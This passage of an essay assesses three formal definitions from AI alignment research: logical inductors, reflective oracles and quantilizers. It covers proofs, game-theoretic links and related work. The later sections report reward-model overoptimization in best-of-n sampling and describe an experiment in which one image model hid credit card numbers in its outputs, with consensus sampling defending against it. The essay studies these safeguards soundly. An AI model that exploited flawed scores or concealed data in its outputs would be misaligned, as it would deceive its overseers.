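### Older ideas about betting and calibration

The definition resembles earlier work in statistics. In 1982 Philip Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, even on only those days selected by a rule that uses earlier results alone. Dawid later pointed out that an opponent can defeat any forecaster by making rain fall exactly when the forecast chance of rain is below 0.5. Claims that refer to their own prices, discussed above, work in the same way, and a logical inductor copes with them because the traders cannot react to a price with perfect precision.

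In 2001 Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk rebuilt much of probability theory on betting games. In their version, an event has probability 0 if a gambler with limited capital has a strategy that makes unlimited money if the event happens. Four years later Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Shafer published a method of forecasting that closely resembles the first step in building a logical inductor. Suppose a gambler's bet depends continuously on the forecast. If the gambler would bet on the event at every forecast, the forecaster announces 1. If the gambler would bet against it at every forecast, the forecaster announces 0. Otherwise the forecaster announces a forecast at which the gambler bets nothing, which exists because a continuous function can't change sign without passing through 0. The logical inductor needs forecasts for many sentences at once, so its construction uses Brouwer's fixed-point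 theorem instead.

These came first and belong to the same tradition of reasoning about bets that Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge as a main inspiration, so they are better described as ancestors than as independent discoveries. They are also not equivalent to the later definition. Dawid's forecaster learns each result before making the next forecast, whereas a sentence may never be proved or disproved and may be logically connected with many others. The similarity shows that betting against continuous strategies is a productive idea, but not that other people arrived at the logical inductor. Inductive coherence, another condition from 2016, came from an overlapping group of authors. Every logical inductor satisfies it, but it is weaker, so it isn't a rediscovery.

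### Slow, late and not unique

The algorithm is extremely slow. To test one list of prices, it must check every combination of true and false for the traded sentences. With 20 sentences there are over a million combinations, and it may have to test a vast number of lists each day.

A better algorithm could help only up to a point, because the definition rules out fast logical inductors for theories that can express claims about the market. Suppose an efficient program could calculate today's price for "the price of this claim today is below 50 cents". A trader could run the program to find out whether the claim is true, then buy one share if it is and sell one if it isn't. The order is a fixed number, so it is continuous, and it gains at least 50 cents. By trading on one such claim at a time, the trader would exploit the market. A logical inductor must therefore spend more time calculating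 its prices than the traders get for writing their strategies.

The definition gives no useful rates for a similar reason. A market can have absurd prices for any finite number of days and still be a logical inductor, so no theorem about all logical inductors can guarantee good prices by a given date. A definition that did so would need a further condition.

The definition also allows more than one set of beliefs. All logical inductors for the same theory agree in the limit about what the theory can prove or refute. For a sentence the theory can't settle, the limiting price only has to lie strictly between 0 and 1, by a margin that depends on the sentence's complexity and on a constant that the theorems don't specify. The construction also involves arbitrary choices, such as the order of the traders. This matters more to someone who wants the right probability for an undecidable axiom than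 to a mathematician who wants to know whether a conjecture has a proof.

A stranger consequence is that a market with perfect prices can fail to be a logical inductor. In arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, a program can decide every sentence, so a market could price every truth at 1 and every falsehood at 0 from the start. Suppose a trader buys one share in a new false claim every day at price 0, first "1 = 2", then "2 = 3" and so on. If the deductive process refutes only one of these claims every two days, the trader holds 50 unrefuted shares after 100 days. In some plausible world these shares are worth $50, and this figure grows without limit, although the trader will never receive any money. Under the definition, this counts as exploiting the market, so the market is not a logical inductor.

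This suggests that the definition of exploitation is not quite right, since it counts unrealized gains. But the proof of non-dogmatism depends on these gains, because a sentence that nobody can settle never pays out. A weaker definition would let the perfect market qualify, but non-dogmatism would then need a different proof.

The choice of traders is also open. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter time limit on traders would give inductors that run faster but are less capable, and a looser limit would do the opposite. They chose polynomial time because it is convenient. If an efficient program can list a sequence of theorems, another can list every second one, or those in positions 1, 4, 9 and so on, so it makes little difference that the paper's results are about the nth sentence on day n. Oesterheld and colleagues use a different class of time limits for their hypotheses. Because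 each choice gives its own kind of inductor, the logical inductor is more like the definitions of a random sequence, which vary with the bets one allows, than like the definition of a computable function, where every serious attempt led to the same class.

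## How good a definition is the reflective oracle?

Fallenstein and colleagues defined reflective oracles so that idealised players could predict one another without running each other's programs for ever. A halting oracle would not be enough, because it can answer questions about ordinary programs but not about players who consult an oracle themselves.

A query consists of a program and a threshold p, which is a fraction from 0 to 1. It asks, roughly, whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above p. The program may toss coins and query the oracle, but it must stop with probability 1 and output 0 or 1. An oracle is reflective if it follows these rules for every such query:

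- If the program outputs 1 with a probability above p, the oracle always answers 1.
- If that probability is below p, the oracle always answers 0.
- If it is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer and may choose at random.

Each answer is independent of the others, even when a program repeats a query. We can therefore describe an oracle completely by giving, for each query, the probability that it answers 1.

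### A program that contradicts the oracle

A reflective oracle could not exist if it were not allowed to answer at random. Suppose a program L obtains its own code, as Kleene's recursion theorem allows, asks the oracle about itself with threshold ½, and outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability r, then L outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

1. Suppose r is less than ½. Then L outputs 1 with a probability above ½, so the oracle must always answer 1. But that would make r equal to 1.
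2. Suppose r is greater than ½. Then L outputs 1 with a probability below ½, so the oracle must always answer 0. But that would make r equal to 0.
3. Suppose r is ½. Then L outputs 1 with a probability of exactly ½. This is the threshold, so the oracle may answer at random, and there is no contradiction.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query like a fair coin. If L used the threshold ⅓ instead, the same argument would give r = ⅔.

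### Why a reflective oracle exists

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can answer every query consistently, which one well-behaved answer does not show. They start with an arbitrary guess that gives each query a probability of being answered 1 and each program a probability of outputting 1. They then correct each number in the guess using the others.

A program that has stopped gets 1 or 0, depending on its output. Any other program gets the number of the state it reaches after one more step. If that step is a coin toss or an oracle query, the program gets the average of the numbers for the two possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. A query gets 1 if the number for its program is above the threshold and 0 if it is below. If the two are equal, any number from 0 to 1 counts as a correction.

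A guess describes a reflective oracle if it is one of its own corrections. For L, the correction turns every r below ½ into 1 and every r above ½ into 0. On a graph, the line jumps from 1 to 0 and could miss the diagonal, where the corrected number equals the old one. The freedom at the threshold fills the jump with a vertical line, which crosses the diagonal at ½. A general version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some guess is right for all queries at once.

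The threshold rule is therefore proof-generated in Lakatos's sense. L also justifies the rule by showing that we can't drop it. The construction of a logical inductor removes a similar jump by requiring traders to respond continuously to prices.

This proof does not show how to find the oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a program that approximates one. At stage k, the program considers only the first k queries on a fixed list, and only answer probabilities that are multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It checks a set of answers by running the queried programs for k steps. If the set is acceptable, the program tries to extend it to stage k + 1. If it can't, it goes back and tries another set.

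Each stage has only finitely many sets to try, and the existence proof guarantees that the search never runs out of candidates. The program therefore settles on a series of finer and finer answers, whose limit is a reflective oracle. But nobody watching the program can tell whether it will later change an early answer, so the oracle is only limit-computable.

### The link with Nash equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Game theorists usually describe a game by listing its players and their options. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted instead to treat the other players as an ordinary part of the world, like rocks or clouds.

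Suppose a player has two actions, 0 and 1, whose expected payoffs are a and b, both between 0 and 1. The player writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (b − a + 1)/2, which is above ½ exactly when action 1 is better. The player then queries the oracle about this program with threshold ½ and takes the action the oracle returns. The program can simulate the whole world, including the other players, because those players only query the oracle and so always finish.

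In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Let action 1 be heads, and suppose the first player shows heads with probability x and the second with probability y.

1. The first player's payoff is y for heads and 1 − y for tails, so its program outputs 1 with probability y. It must show heads if y is above ½ and tails if y is below ½.
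2. The second player's program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. It must show heads if x is below ½ and tails if x is above ½.
3. If y is above ½, x must be 1, and then y must be 0. If y is below ½, x must be 0, and then y must be 1. Both are contradictions, so y is ½. By a similar argument, x is ½ too.

This is the only Nash equilibrium of the game. In general, players of this kind play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on the queries they make, and every equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle.

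Fallenstein and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction. Given a finite set of programs and thresholds, where the programs query the oracle only about one another and only a limited number of times, they build a game in which every Nash equilibrium gives an oracle that is reflective on that set. For the program L, the game has three players. The result ties the definition to a concept that economists had used for decades, which is better evidence for the definition than a list of properties chosen for the purpose. But the authors were aiming for this link, so it should surprise us less than one they had not looked for.

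### Does the oracle explain why players randomise?

Randomising in matching pennies is puzzling because a player gains nothing by it when the opponent shows heads half the time. Heads and tails are then equally good, so the player might as well always show heads. Classical game theory allows players to randomise, but it does not explain why they would choose the right odds.

The oracle partly explains why players randomise. They do it because they can't recognise a tie between two actions, not because they want to be unpredictable. The proofs of Wyeth and colleagues make clear that a program with a reflective oracle can calculate the value of each action to any precision, but if two values are equal, no finite calculation will reveal it. So the program can't follow the rule "if there is a tie, show heads". It can ask the oracle which action is better, but in a tie the answer may be random.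 Leike and colleagues note that a deterministic best strategy always exists, but that typically no program with the oracle can compute it.

The odds are harder to explain this way. The oracle answers fifty-fifty in matching pennies because any other odds would make its answers inconsistent, and we defined it to be consistent. John Nash himself used Kakutani's theorem to prove in 1950 that equilibria exist. A critic can fairly say that much of the equilibrium is built into the definition.

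Dean Foster and Peyton Young published an argument in 2001 that raises another objection. If we add a tiny random amount to each payoff, the players will almost never face an exact tie, so rational players will not randomise. If they could predict each other, each would exploit the other's fixed choice. They must therefore fail either to predict each other or to act rationally.

Wyeth and colleagues have two replies. First, their players consider only countably many possibilities, so the payoffs cannot change by arbitrary real numbers. Second, the players' beliefs include programs that may never stop, and the oracle can count these in more than one way, including a way that makes the two actions exactly equal in value. The second reply saves the theorem but weakens the explanation, because the tie depends on how the oracle counts programs unrelated to the game.

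### Agents that contain their own kind

Researchers first extended the definition to AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI predicts the results of its actions with a version of Solomonoff's universal predictor, and chooses the action with the best expected reward. It considers every world that a program could produce. But no program can compute AIXI, so it never considers a world that contains another AIXI. In 2015 Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor proposed versions of the predictor and the agent that use a reflective oracle.

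Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains why a more powerful ordinary oracle would not solve the problem. If we give programs any deterministic oracle, the best predictor for those programs makes forecasts that none of them can compute. A stronger oracle would let programs compute those forecasts, but it would also create new programs to predict, and none of them could compute the forecasts of the best predictor for this larger set. A reflective oracle avoids this because the best predictor is one of the programs it predicts.

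The same feature matters for the grain of truth problem. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players of an infinitely repeated game learn to play an approximate Nash equilibrium if each acts optimally on its beliefs and assigns positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. They called this positive probability a grain of truth. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies of players who believe their opponents' strategies come from that class.

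Small classes of strategies that contain their own best replies are easy to find. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the game is repeated, one such class consists of the strategies that cooperate until round t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. A player who expects one of these strategies but does not know t does best by using another of them. If we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the class no longer contains the best reply.

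Leike and colleagues proposed the class of all strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can carry out. This class includes every computable strategy. A player who is unsure which strategy it faces is in effect playing against a weighted average of the whole class. The class contains such an average, and it also contains a best reply to that average, because a program can compare two actions with one query to the oracle.

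John Nachbar proved that, for many repeated games, no class can meet four plausible conditions at once. One of them requires, roughly, that for every randomising strategy the class contains a deterministic one that only makes moves the randomising one might make. The new class fails this condition. A strategy can ask the oracle in round t what the tth program would do, and then do the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the class comes from some program on the list, say number 50, and in round 50 it makes a move that the contrary strategy never makes. The definition therefore helps show which of Nachbar's conditions we can give up.

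### A repair after nine years

The title of the 2016 paper announces a formal solution, but Wyeth and colleagues judge that the paper did not "fully correctly formulate or prove" one for Kalai and Lehrer's problem. This was partly self-criticism, since Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers. The 2016 paper concentrated on games whose rules the players do not know. For games with known rules, it stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied immediately, but it did not construct the class of strategies the theorem needs. It also wrongly stated that every player must know the others are Bayesian.

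In their 2025 paper, Wyeth and colleagues construct the class and a suitable average of its members. The usual weights, which favour short programs, may not add up to 1, so they define a program that refers to its own completed forecasts and use the oracle to make up the missing probability. They then prove that in any computable repeated game, players who start from this average eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium.

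The mistake was in an application of the definition, and the repair left the definition almost unchanged. But anyone counting the definition's uses in 2020 would have included a solution that had not yet been properly proved.

An example from Leike and colleagues shows why unknown games require a different kind of player. In matching pennies, one player repeats "heads, heads, tails" while the other always shows heads. The first player wins two rounds in three and could win them all by showing heads every time. But it starts out nearly certain that any change of plan would end its rewards forever, so it never tests this belief, and the two players never reach an equilibrium.

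Thompson sampling avoids the trap. The player occasionally picks a hypothesis about the world at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were true. This makes the player explore enough to learn how to play well.

### A theorem without oracles

Wyeth and colleagues' main result is that there are limit-computable strategies for any number of players such that, in every computable game, the probability that each player is within any chosen margin of a best reply approaches 1. They state this without mentioning an oracle, using only terms that are older than the 2015 definition. The 2016 paper already contained almost the same statement as a corollary.

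In the proof, the players use Thompson sampling and share a reflective oracle. Since one such oracle is limit-computable, a program can approximate both the oracle and the players, so the conclusion does not mention the oracle. By Malliaris and Peretz's test, the definition is therefore useful if it is integral to the proof. It seems to be, because even if we replaced the word "oracle" with a description of the search through finite sets of answers, we would still have to prove that the limit of those answers is consistent.

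The strategies are only limit-computable, so the result is less practical than it may sound. But economists posed the underlying problem more than twenty years before anyone defined a reflective oracle, so they can't have devised it to suit the definition.

The definition also filled a gap in a theory of self-prediction. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues described Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. Their results assumed that the agent's strategy belongs to the class it uses to predict itself, but they gave no class with this property. Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct one, though another condition in the 2023 work remains unproved. Hutter co-wrote both papers, so this is not an independent use of the definition.

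### A rival oracle

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls the reflective oracle a "landmark mathematical construction" and uses it in one version of its theory. Another version instead uses an oracle that answers questions about a single predictor, namely whether its probability that the next bit is 1, after a given history, is greater than p. The predictor is a weighted average over programs that can query this oracle, so the definition is circular in the same way as the reflective oracle's. The new oracle may also answer at random when the probability equals p.

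The change addresses how a reflective oracle handles programs that never stop. If a program outputs nothing, the oracle may treat it as if it output 1 with an arbitrary probability, which then enters the predictor's forecasts. The new oracle leaves such programs out of the average, as Solomonoff's original predictor did, but it has drawbacks of its own.

| | Reflective oracle | Rival oracle |
|---|---|---|
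| Subject of the questions | Any program with the oracle | One universal predictor |
| Programs that never stop | Add arbitrary amounts to forecasts | Add nothing |
| Agents' starting beliefs | Can differ | Must be the same |
| Questions to the oracle | No limit | A limited number for each output |
| Planning | Over an endless future | A limited number of steps ahead |

No theorem shows that the two oracles are equivalent, and the differences in the table suggest that they are not. Work on the new oracle started from the reflective one, so it is not an independent rediscovery. The new oracle does show that other people need something of this kind, and that the 2015 definition is not the only way to provide it.

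### Learning half a pattern

Kusum uses reflective oracles for prediction, without games. Suppose that in an endless sequence of bits, every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. A good predictor should learn the rule for the even bits even though it can't learn one for the odd bits.

Solomonoff's predictor can fail at this. In 2011 Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane constructed a sequence in which every even bit obeys the rule and the odd bits are chosen using the predictor's forecasts. On this sequence, the predictor gives the correct even bit a probability well below 1 infinitely often.

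Kusum proves that the predictor based on a reflective oracle always learns such a rule. The proof compares it with a rival built from its own forecasts:

1. The rival copies the predictor's forecasts for the odd bits. For each even bit, it gives probability 1 to a repetition.
2. A program with the oracle can compute the predictor's forecasts, so it can compute the rival's too. The rival is therefore one of the hypotheses that the predictor takes into account.
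3. Because the predictor gives every hypothesis some weight, there is a positive number c such that the predictor's probability for the sequence so far never falls below c times the rival's.
4. The two differ only on the even bits, where the rival always gives the correct bit probability 1. So if we multiply together the probabilities that the predictor gave to all the correct even bits so far, the product never falls below c.
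5. If infinitely many of those probabilities were below 0.9, the product would shrink to 0. The same holds for any other number below 1, so the probabilities approach 1.

Step 2 of the proof fails for the ordinary predictor because its forecasts are only limit-computable, so the rival is not among its hypotheses. A reflective oracle is one remedy. Another is to rescale the ordinary predictor's forecasts so that they add up to 1. Lattimore and colleagues showed that the rescaled predictor learns every computable rule of this kind, but they left open whether it also learns rules that only give probabilities for the selected bits. Kusum's theorem covers these rules for the reflective predictor, as well as rules that give only a range, such as "the next bit is 1 with a probability between 0.6 and 0.7".

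Kusum proves calibration by comparing the predictor with another rival, one that shifts the predictor's forecasts slightly. The result concerns the forecasts in some range, with less weight given to those near its ends. If their total weight grows without limit, the difference between their weighted average and the weighted proportion of 1s tends to zero, whatever the sequence. If the forecasts stayed too high or too low, the rival would outperform the predictor by more than the rival's weight allows. Garrabrant and colleagues could prove this kind of convergence for logical inductors only with an extra condition on feedback. Kusum's predictor has an easier task because it sees each bit before it forecasts the next.

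The definition of the reflective oracle unifies partial rules and calibration, two subjects that look different, and we can check this in the proofs. Both proofs build a rival from the predictor's forecasts and use the fact that the oracle makes this rival one of the predictor's hypotheses. Without that fact, both would fail at the same step.

Every hypothesis that we can compute from the predictor's forecasts belongs to the class. Kusum also asks whether we can compute every hypothesis in the class from the forecasts, and constructs a predictor for which we can. It stores the probabilities of all the hypotheses in its forecasts after the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. To store the number p, it forecasts 1 with probability ⅓ + p/3. No sequence begins with more than one of these histories, so the stored numbers change at most one forecast along any sequence, and the predictor stays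 nearly as good as before.

This gives a second description of the class, as everything computable from one predictor. Two descriptions of the same class can be a sign that it is natural. Here the evidence is weak, because Kusum built the class into the predictor. The evidence would be stronger if the standard predictor had the same property, but that question is open.

### How far the users overlap

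Most of this later use comes from a small group of people. Taylor, who also devised the quantilizer, co-wrote the original definition, the 2015 paper on AIXI, the 2016 paper and, with Wyeth, the 2025 paper. Fallenstein co-wrote the first three. Kusum wrote the 2026 paper alone, but Wyeth was one of the project's two mentors.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* is the main exception. Most of its thirteen authors work at Google, and none wrote any of the 2015 and 2016 papers. Hutter is the only one who also worked on the 2025 paper with Wyeth. The paper is good evidence that the definition is useful outside the original group, although its authors work in the AIXI tradition and so already had the problem that the definition solves. All these later papers start from the 2015 definition, so none counts as a rediscovery.

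### Which reflective oracle?

There are many reflective oracles, whereas the halting oracle is unique because its questions have only one set of correct answers. For example, a program can ask a reflective oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, then output the answer. The oracle can always answer 1, always answer 0 or toss a fair coin without contradiction. A theorem about extending partial oracles shows that each choice belongs to some complete reflective oracle.

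Programs that never stop leave the oracle far more freedom. If a program runs for ever on every input, the oracle can treat it as likely to output 1 on some inputs and 0 on others, in any pattern, even one that no program could compute. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that every probability distribution is computable with the help of some reflective oracle. It follows that not all reflective oracles are limit-computable. Some contain the answers to the halting problem, although Leike and colleagues proved that no single program can extract those answers from every reflective oracle.

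The papers also differ in how they treat programs that might never stop. The basic 2015 definition covers only programs that stop with probability 1. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs for ever. The 2016 definition lets the oracle answer at random for any threshold from 0.3 to 0.5. The 2025 definition requires it to choose one cut-off in that range and to answer 1 for every threshold below the cut-off and 0 for every threshold above. This is a modest objection, because the versions agree about every program that is certain to stop, and mathematicians often adjust how a definition handles edge cases. But the predictors and players in the later papers depend on how the oracle handles programs that might not stop.

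The choice of oracle also matters to the players. Suppose two drivers approach each other and are safe only if both keep left or both keep right. Both arrangements are Nash equilibria, and each corresponds to a reflective oracle. The drivers pass safely if they consult the same one of these oracles, but if they consult different ones, each makes the best choice according to their own oracle and they crash.

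All the theorems about games therefore assume that the players share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for real players. They suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. An agent that only predicts itself can more plausibly use one oracle throughout. For players with nothing in common, the definition assumes some of the coordination that a theory of games should explain.

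Wyeth and colleagues leave open how central reflective oracles are among the possible solutions to the grain of truth problem, how far they are unique, and what they all have in common. Every reflective oracle makes available any distribution that an ordinary program can approximate to a precision chosen in advance. Nobody knows whether any other distribution is available with all of them. If none is, every strategy that the oracle adds to the ordinary computable ones depends on which oracle the players share.

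## How good a definition is the quantilizer?

The quantilizer is much simpler to define than the logical inductor or the reflective oracle. MIRI's example of the problem the quantilizer addresses is a program that is told to make money on the stock market and does not account for whether it causes a crash.

### The rule and its guarantee

The definition uses a score for each action, a base distribution over the actions and a fraction q. We rank the actions, highest score first, and take them from the top until their base probabilities add up to q. If the last action would take the total past q, we count only the part of its probability that fits. We then pick one of these actions at random, in proportion to the probability we counted for each.

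With q = 1, the rule reproduces the base distribution. As q shrinks towards 0, the rule approaches taking the highest-scoring action with nonzero base probability.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions and q is 0.01. The quantilizer keeps the ten with the highest scores and picks each with probability 0.1. Suppose one of the 1,000 actions would cause a disaster that the score doesn't reflect. Its base probability is 0.001, and the quantilizer can raise this to at most 0.1. A maximizer would take the disastrous action every time if it had the highest score.

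Jessica Taylor's guarantee covers any hidden cost that is never negative. It states that the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution. The proof has three steps:

1. The rule divides the base probability of each action it keeps by q, or does so with part of that probability for the last action, and it drops the others. So no action's probability grows by a factor of more than 1/q.
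2. The expected cost is the sum, over all actions, of the cost times the probability. No cost is negative, so each term grows by a factor of at most 1/q.
3. The whole sum therefore grows by a factor of at most 1/q.

The proof never uses the score, so the guarantee holds however misleading the score is.

### Two descriptions of one rule

The quantilizer is a less arbitrary compromise than it may look. Suppose we want a rule whose expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the hidden cost turns out to be. The acceptable rules are exactly those that raise no action's probability by a factor of more than 1/q. If a rule raised some action's probability by more than that, the whole cost might lie on that action, and the rule would exceed the limit.

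Among these rules, we want the one with the highest expected score. Each action can receive at most its base probability divided by q, and the probabilities must sum to 1. Moving probability from a lower-scoring action to a higher-scoring one always raises the expected score, so we should give the best action the maximum probability it can receive, then the next best, and so on until none is left, which gives us the quantilizer.

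The recipe "sample from the best fraction q" therefore describes the same rule as the optimisation problem "get the highest score within the limit", apart from ties. The recipe isn't gerrymandered, because it follows from a requirement that doesn't mention fractions of a ranking.

The requirement also exposes a flaw in some alternatives. As Carey explains in the post *When to use quantilization*, a program that maximises its score minus a penalty for unusual actions usually ends up taking one fixed action. If that action had a base probability of 0.001, the program has made it 1,000 times more likely.

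According to a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers*, a common method of training language models penalises the average departure from an earlier model. This penalty spreads the choices out more, but it sets no fixed limit on how much any single probability can grow, so a high enough score can still make a very unlikely answer almost certain.

### The assumption that matters

The proof assumes that hidden costs are never negative. Carey examines what happens when hidden benefits are possible. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 actions have a hidden benefit of 1, while the ten with the highest scores each have a hidden harm of 99. The hidden effects average zero under the base distribution, so the base looks harmless. But the quantilizer chooses only from the ten harmful actions, so its average hidden effect is −99.

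If hidden benefits have a known upper limit, quantilizing gives a weaker guarantee, but still the best one available. If neither hidden benefits nor harms are limited, only exact imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee. If harms are limited but benefits are not, either imitation or plain maximisation gives a better guarantee than a quantilizer with q between 0 and 1.

The definition therefore does well on one part of the test of explanation, because we can see which assumption the result depends on and what fails without it. That dependence also means that the quantilizer suits only some of the problems where the score may be wrong. In the post, Carey considers a fully general, autonomous task, where an action's distant effects could be extremely good or extremely bad, and in that case only imitation is safe.

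### The same formula in finance

A quantilizer's expected score is the average score of the best fraction q of the base distribution. Banks measure risk with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst fraction q of cases. If we read the scores as losses, the two numbers are the same.

Suppose the 1,000 actions have scores from 1 to 1,000. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer takes those with scores from 991 to 1,000, and their average is 995.5. We can also reach this number through a formula for expected shortfall. Choose any threshold t, and call the amount by which a score exceeds t its excess, or 0 if it does not exceed t. Then:

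1. No score is higher than t plus its excess.
2. The excess is never negative, so we can treat it as a cost. Any rule within the 1/q limit has an expected excess of at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.
3. So no such rule has an expected score above t plus the base distribution's expected excess divided by q.

With t = 990, the expected excess is (1 + 2 + … + 10)/1,000 = 0.055. Dividing by 0.01 gives 5.5, and adding 990 gives 995.5. The quantilizer reaches this ceiling, which gives a second proof that it is the best rule within the limit.

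*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) credits a mirror image of this formula to Rockafellar and colleagues and uses it to train programs that avoid bad outcomes. The bounded-ratio description is also standard in risk theory, where expected shortfall is the highest expected loss under any distribution that raises no probability by more than a factor of 1/q.

The agreement is a theorem whether or not the definition came from finance. Neither MIRI's announcement nor Carey's paper mentions expected shortfall, which makes that origin less likely but doesn't rule it out.

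Finance and Taylor's work share a number and the limit that produces it, but the purposes differ. In finance, the distribution within the limit represents bad luck that a bank should prepare for, while in Taylor's work it describes how the machine actually behaves.

The link to expected shortfall also tightens the cost bound. If we apply expected shortfall to the hidden cost instead of the score, the quantilizer's expected cost can't exceed the average cost of the costliest fraction q of the base distribution. If every action costs between 0.9 and 1.1, for example, this bound is at most 1.1, whereas the original bound with q = 0.01 is at least 90.

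### Older and later relatives

The idea of selecting a top fraction existed before 2015. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) analyses a search method that repeatedly samples solutions and refocuses on the percentage with the highest scores. One exact round would be quantilization. Two exact rounds with q = 0.1 would keep the best tenth of the best tenth, which is the same as one round with q = 0.01.

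People use the cross-entropy method to search harder, which is the opposite of Taylor's purpose. Taylor's contribution was to stop after a chosen amount of selection and prove what this guarantees.

Carey says that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch independently rediscovered quantilization in *Prediction and Control with Temporal Segment Models* (2017). They were planning with a learned model of the world, where the score is the performance that the model predicts. Carey adds that they did not analyse in much detail why the approach works, and does not prove that their method is equivalent to Taylor's. This is evidence that people with similar problems find similar remedies, but it is weaker evidence than the theorem about expected shortfall.

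### Taking the best of n

Users of language models often have a model write n answers to a question, then score the answers and keep the best. This is called best-of-n sampling, and it satisfies the same kind of bound as a quantilizer, with n in place of 1/q. The answer kept is one of the n, so if no cost is negative, its cost is at most the sum of all n costs. The expected sum is n times the expected cost of a single answer.

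Best-of-100 is therefore comparable to a quantilizer with q = 0.01. In the example with 1,000 actions, suppose the disastrous action has the highest score. Best-of-100 takes it whenever it comes up among the 100 draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.095. The quantilizer takes it with probability 0.1.

The optimality result implies that best-of-n can't have a higher expected score than the quantilizer with q = 1/n. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, best-of-100 averages about 0.990 and the quantilizer 0.995. Best-of-n makes up for this small loss by being easy to run, because it needs only samples, not the score at which the best hundredth begins. The comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends best-of-n as a simpler method that is almost as good.

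The proof for best-of-n also explains why such bounds hold. Best-of-n draws n answers from the base distribution and returns the one with the highest untrusted score. However flawed the score is, the procedure can return a harmful answer only if one is among the n draws, and the probability of that is at most n times the probability that a single draw is harmful.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model answer school mathematics problems and a separate reward model score the answers. As the list of answers grew, accuracy rose to 79.3 per cent and then fell to 71.5 per cent at n = 512. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3 per cent to 1.7 per cent. With long lists, the reward model increasingly picked unusual answers that it overrated.

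Their remedy is to train a second network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unusual, so the method lowers its score. This kept accuracy on the school problems at 81.1 per cent with 512 answers. On the harder tasks, choosing by the combined score reached only 11.0 per cent with 512 answers, while choosing the most predictable answer and ignoring the reward model reached 22.1 per cent.

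The cost bound is useful only for harms that are very rare under the base distribution, so it doesn't help with ordinary mistakes like these. If a single answer is wrong a fifth of the time, the bound for n = 5 is 100 per cent. But the rise and fall in accuracy supports the worry behind the definition, that selecting harder on a flawed score can make results worse.

Yu and colleagues also describe a 2025 method by Huang and colleagues that keeps the selected answers close to the original distribution. They consider it too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike, and the same complaint applies to quantilizers. How much this matters depends on the kind of harm one fears. A method that detects warning signs can do better when there are signs to find, but a quantilizer's guarantee covers harms that nobody can recognise in advance.

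### Agreement among several models

A quantilizer needs one distribution that we trust. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, start from several models, of which some unknown group is safe. Suppose there are k models and we think that s of them are safe. The algorithm works in rounds:

1. Pick a model at random and have it produce an answer.
2. Find the probability that each of the k models gives to this answer.
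3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. If the answer is rejected, try again. After R failed rounds, return nothing.

In each round, the chance of returning a particular answer is the average of the s smallest probabilities the models give it. Suppose s is 2, and two safe models give a dangerous answer probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.0003, while a third gives it 0.9. Each round then has a 0.0002 chance of returning the answer, so the chance of returning it within four rounds is at most 0.0008. Picking a model at random and using its answer would return it about 30 per cent of the time.

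In general, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no algorithm offers a better trade-off between this guarantee and the chance of returning nothing, much as Taylor proved that quantilizers make the best use of their limit. Kalai and colleagues' proof about hidden messages works like the argument for best-of-n. We can imagine the safe models generating a list of R answers, with the other models affecting only which one the algorithm returns, if any.

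| Rule | What we have to trust | Largest factor by which risk can grow | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | One base distribution | 1/q | A random action from the best fraction q |
| Best-of-n | One base distribution | n | The highest-scoring of n draws |
| Consensus sampling | Some s of k models | R, compared with the average of the s safest | An answer on which enough models agree, or nothing |

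In a small experiment, Kalai and colleagues used three sources of images, one of which hid a credit card number in each picture. Across 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned a picture from that source. At R = 1 it returned nothing for 37 per cent of the prompts, while at R = 4 it returned a picture for every prompt. A serious limitation is that even harmless language models may rarely give similar probabilities to the same long answer, so the algorithm may return nothing most of the time.

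Kalai and colleagues trace their approach to 2023 work by Vyas and colleagues on preventing models from copying protected texts. Neither their discussion of related work nor the introduction by Yu and colleagues mentions quantilizers. They seem to have reached a similar bound by another route.

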